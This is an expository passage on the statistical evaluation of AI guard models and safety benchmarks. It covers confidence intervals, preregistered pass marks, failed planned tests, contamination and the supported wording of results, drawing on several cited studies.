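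Kaur also stresses that clean benchmark results, however many, can't bound a guard's error rate in deployment without an assumption linking the benchmark to deployment. A guard that makes no errors on 59 textbook questions could still block half of a hospital's messages about overdoses.

### Locked data that support only an estimate

Bi and colleagues' study also shows how one set of locked data can support an estimate for one question and a test for another. They froze a rule for deciding when to depart from a fixed plan for testing cancer drugs, and applied it to 254 families of cell lines. In seven families, departing from the plan would have brought a clear gain. The rule picked none of them, a rate of 0 with an interval of 0 to 0.41. They labeled this result "Estimation only" because they had set no minimum for that rate.

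The label is right, though the lack of a minimum isn't the only problem. With seven cases, even a rule that picked six of them would have had an interval from about 0.42 to nearly 1. A guard benchmark with seven examples of some category of harm can support an estimate for that category and very little else. (The interval also depends on the method. Bi and colleagues used an exact one, and the Wilson formula would give 0 to 0.35.)

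Bi and colleagues did have a limit for mistaken picks on the same locked data. The rule made none among the 244 families where departing from the plan would have gained little or nothing, which put the upper bound at 2.15%, well under the 5% limit. But it passed by never picking anything, just as a guard that lets every message through has an FPR of zero. To guard against this, they had also required a positive average gain. The gain was zero, so the claim as a whole failed.

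A planned test that fails should stay on the record as a failed test. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added components to a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts. Only authorised requests could use the new components, which they predicted would improve the model's use of software tools. On a sealed test of 160 tasks, which they opened once, the success rate was 15.0% without the components and 14.4% with them. The difference was −0.6 percentage points, with an interval of −3.75 to 2.5 and p = 0.77, so the test did not support their hypothesis.

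Huang and Singh report this plainly. Unlike the test, the interval also suggests that an improvement of more than 2.5 points is unlikely on tasks of this kind. But it doesn't show that the components make no difference, because the two versions gave different results on only seven of the tasks. If Huang and Singh had relabelled the test "estimation only" after opening it, readers would have seen the same numbers but missed the failed prediction.

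Another of their results shows why the direction of a hypothesis matters. On a separate benchmark of 100 tasks, the new components fixed five failures and caused none. The planned one-sided test, for improvement only, gave p = 0.031 and passed. A two-sided test, for a change in either direction, gives p = 0.0625. An evaluator who chose the direction after seeing five wins and no losses would have to use the second figure.

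A locked plan also can't make a result confirmatory if the researchers measured something else. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026) examined whether certain phrases make a language model leak personal data. The locked plan called for measuring what still leaked after the guard model, Llama Guard 3, checked the output. The researchers never ran that analysis. They instead reported leaks before the guard stage, with a simple pattern-matching filter in place of Llama Guard, so their list of confirmatory results reads "Confirmatory: none". The measurements may be good, but they don't answer the question in the plan.

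Unknown contamination also limits what a test can confirm. If guard A's training data are secret, a planned test can confirm that A labels these 1,000 items more accurately than B, but not that A is better at recognising harm in unfamiliar text. A leads by two points, and a leak covering a fifth of the items could plausibly raise its score by one to four points.

### A pass mark that moved

Epstein tested 28 language models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow. Before the first run, he fixed one main question, whether the leading model would pass or fail. It would pass if its whole Wilson interval was above 90% and fail if the whole interval was below 90%. Otherwise, the benchmark needed more questions.

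In September 2026, after seeing results, he raised the mark to 95%. He disclosed the change and its date in *AusClinBench* (2026) and explained that an error rate of one in ten is too high for decisions about subsidies and vaccines. He also disclosed that a verdict of "fail" would keep the project going and that the higher mark made one easier to reach.

The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 of 137 scored questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. That interval includes both the original 90% mark and the new 95% mark, so the verdict is undecided under either. With two fewer correct answers, the interval would have been 85.3% to 94.9%, which is still undecided under the original mark but a failure under the new one. Epstein says that two wrong answer keys among the model's correct answers would be enough to change the verdict in this way, and he had already found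 and corrected two wrong keys in the test.

He identifies two further weaknesses in his rule. It tests whichever of the 28 models scores highest, which favours lucky ones. It also sets no maximum number of questions, so an evaluator can get a verdict too easily by adding questions and checking again until one appears. If the leading model kept its current score, it would take about 350 questions to put its interval entirely below 95%.

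Changing a standard before opening the final data is much less harmful, but the new standard can still be weak. In another test, Bi and colleagues first required the upper bound on the share of mistaken picks to be at most 35%. During development, they changed this to require only that the observed share be at most 45%. The observed share in the final data was 39.9%, which met the new criterion, but the upper bound was 66.1%. They therefore claim only that the rule met a criterion for the observed share, not that they controlled the error.

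### Intervals or tests?

Some researchers would drop the pass-or-fail tests altogether. They argue that an interval shows how large a difference might be and how precisely the evaluator measured it, while a test reduces all that to a yes or no. The 60–40 example supports their argument, because its p-value falls above or below 0.05 depending on the version of the test, and that shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the two guards. From the interval of roughly 0 to 4 points, a buyer can see that A is probably a little better and could be hardly better at all.

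*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, follows this approach. Its researchers ran each test scene three times, which violates McNemar's assumption that the pairs are independent, so they rely on intervals that allow for the repeats and give p-values only as a secondary summary. They don't correct for the number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that a correction could overturn their findings of equivalence and would make several marginal results non-significant.

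This approach has a weakness because readers still check whether an interval includes zero, which turns it into a test without the protection of a planned threshold. If ten 95% intervals are independent, there is also about a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value, and the one that misses may well be the most striking.

Defenders of confirmatory tests reply that a company must either deploy the guard or not. Without a rule fixed in advance, the people who want to launch can always read an interval favourably. If the FPR interval is 2% to 7%, they can point to the 2% and their critics to the 7%. A rule with a known error rate settles that argument before anyone knows whom it will favour, which is why Kaur wants evaluators to preregister their decision criteria.

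The defenders are right about decisions, but most published benchmark tables aren't used to make one, and for those the advocates of estimation are right. A comparison of ten guards on seven public benchmarks usually isn't meant for a particular deployment, and declaring winners at p < 0.05 adds nothing to the intervals. A regulator or customer with a limit to enforce does need a test, but they can keep the interval by using a rule like Epstein's, which defines in advance which positions of the interval mean pass, fail or undecided. Including "undecided" is valuable because it removes the temptation to read a small, inconclusive test as a pass.

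### Wording the result

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, separate descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from stronger claims that a model is safe enough or adequately protected. They count a claim as the stronger kind if the abstract or conclusion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, whatever the results section contains. The same check works for guard models, where one sentence in the abstract can turn a carefully reported score into the stronger kind of claim.

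The table uses the examples from above, plus a guard that flagged none of 40 harmless prompts.

| Result | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of a difference | "Guard A's accuracy was 2.0 points higher on these 1,000 items (95% interval 0.04 to 3.96)." | "Guard A is confirmed to be better than guard B." |
| Estimate with no errors | "Guard A flagged none of 40 harmless prompts, which is compatible with an FPR of up to 7.2%." | "Guard A has no false positives." |
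| Planned comparison, passed | "In our single planned comparison, guard A was more accurate than guard B on this panel (uncorrected McNemar test, p = 0.046)." | "Guard A is the most accurate guard available." |
| Planned limit, passed | "Guard A flagged none of 59 harmless prompts and met the planned limit: an FPR below 5% on prompts like these, with 95% confidence." | "Guard A will block fewer than 5% of legitimate users." |
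| Planned comparison, failed | "Our planned test did not show that guard A is more accurate than guard B." | "Guards A and B are equally accurate." |

The last unsupported sentence would be acceptable if the evaluator had set an equivalence margin and the interval fell inside it. With a margin of ±5 points, for example, the 60–40 result would count as equivalent.

Any of these sentences should include exact counts and say what the evaluator counted. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports a rate per prompt of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

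For a hosted guard, the sentence also needs a date. Waibl and colleagues found that the FPR of Lakera Guard, a commercial guard, had risen on harmless prompts from 16.0% to 20.3% since a run about six months earlier, most likely because the vendor had updated it. That change is twice guard A's lead over guard B.
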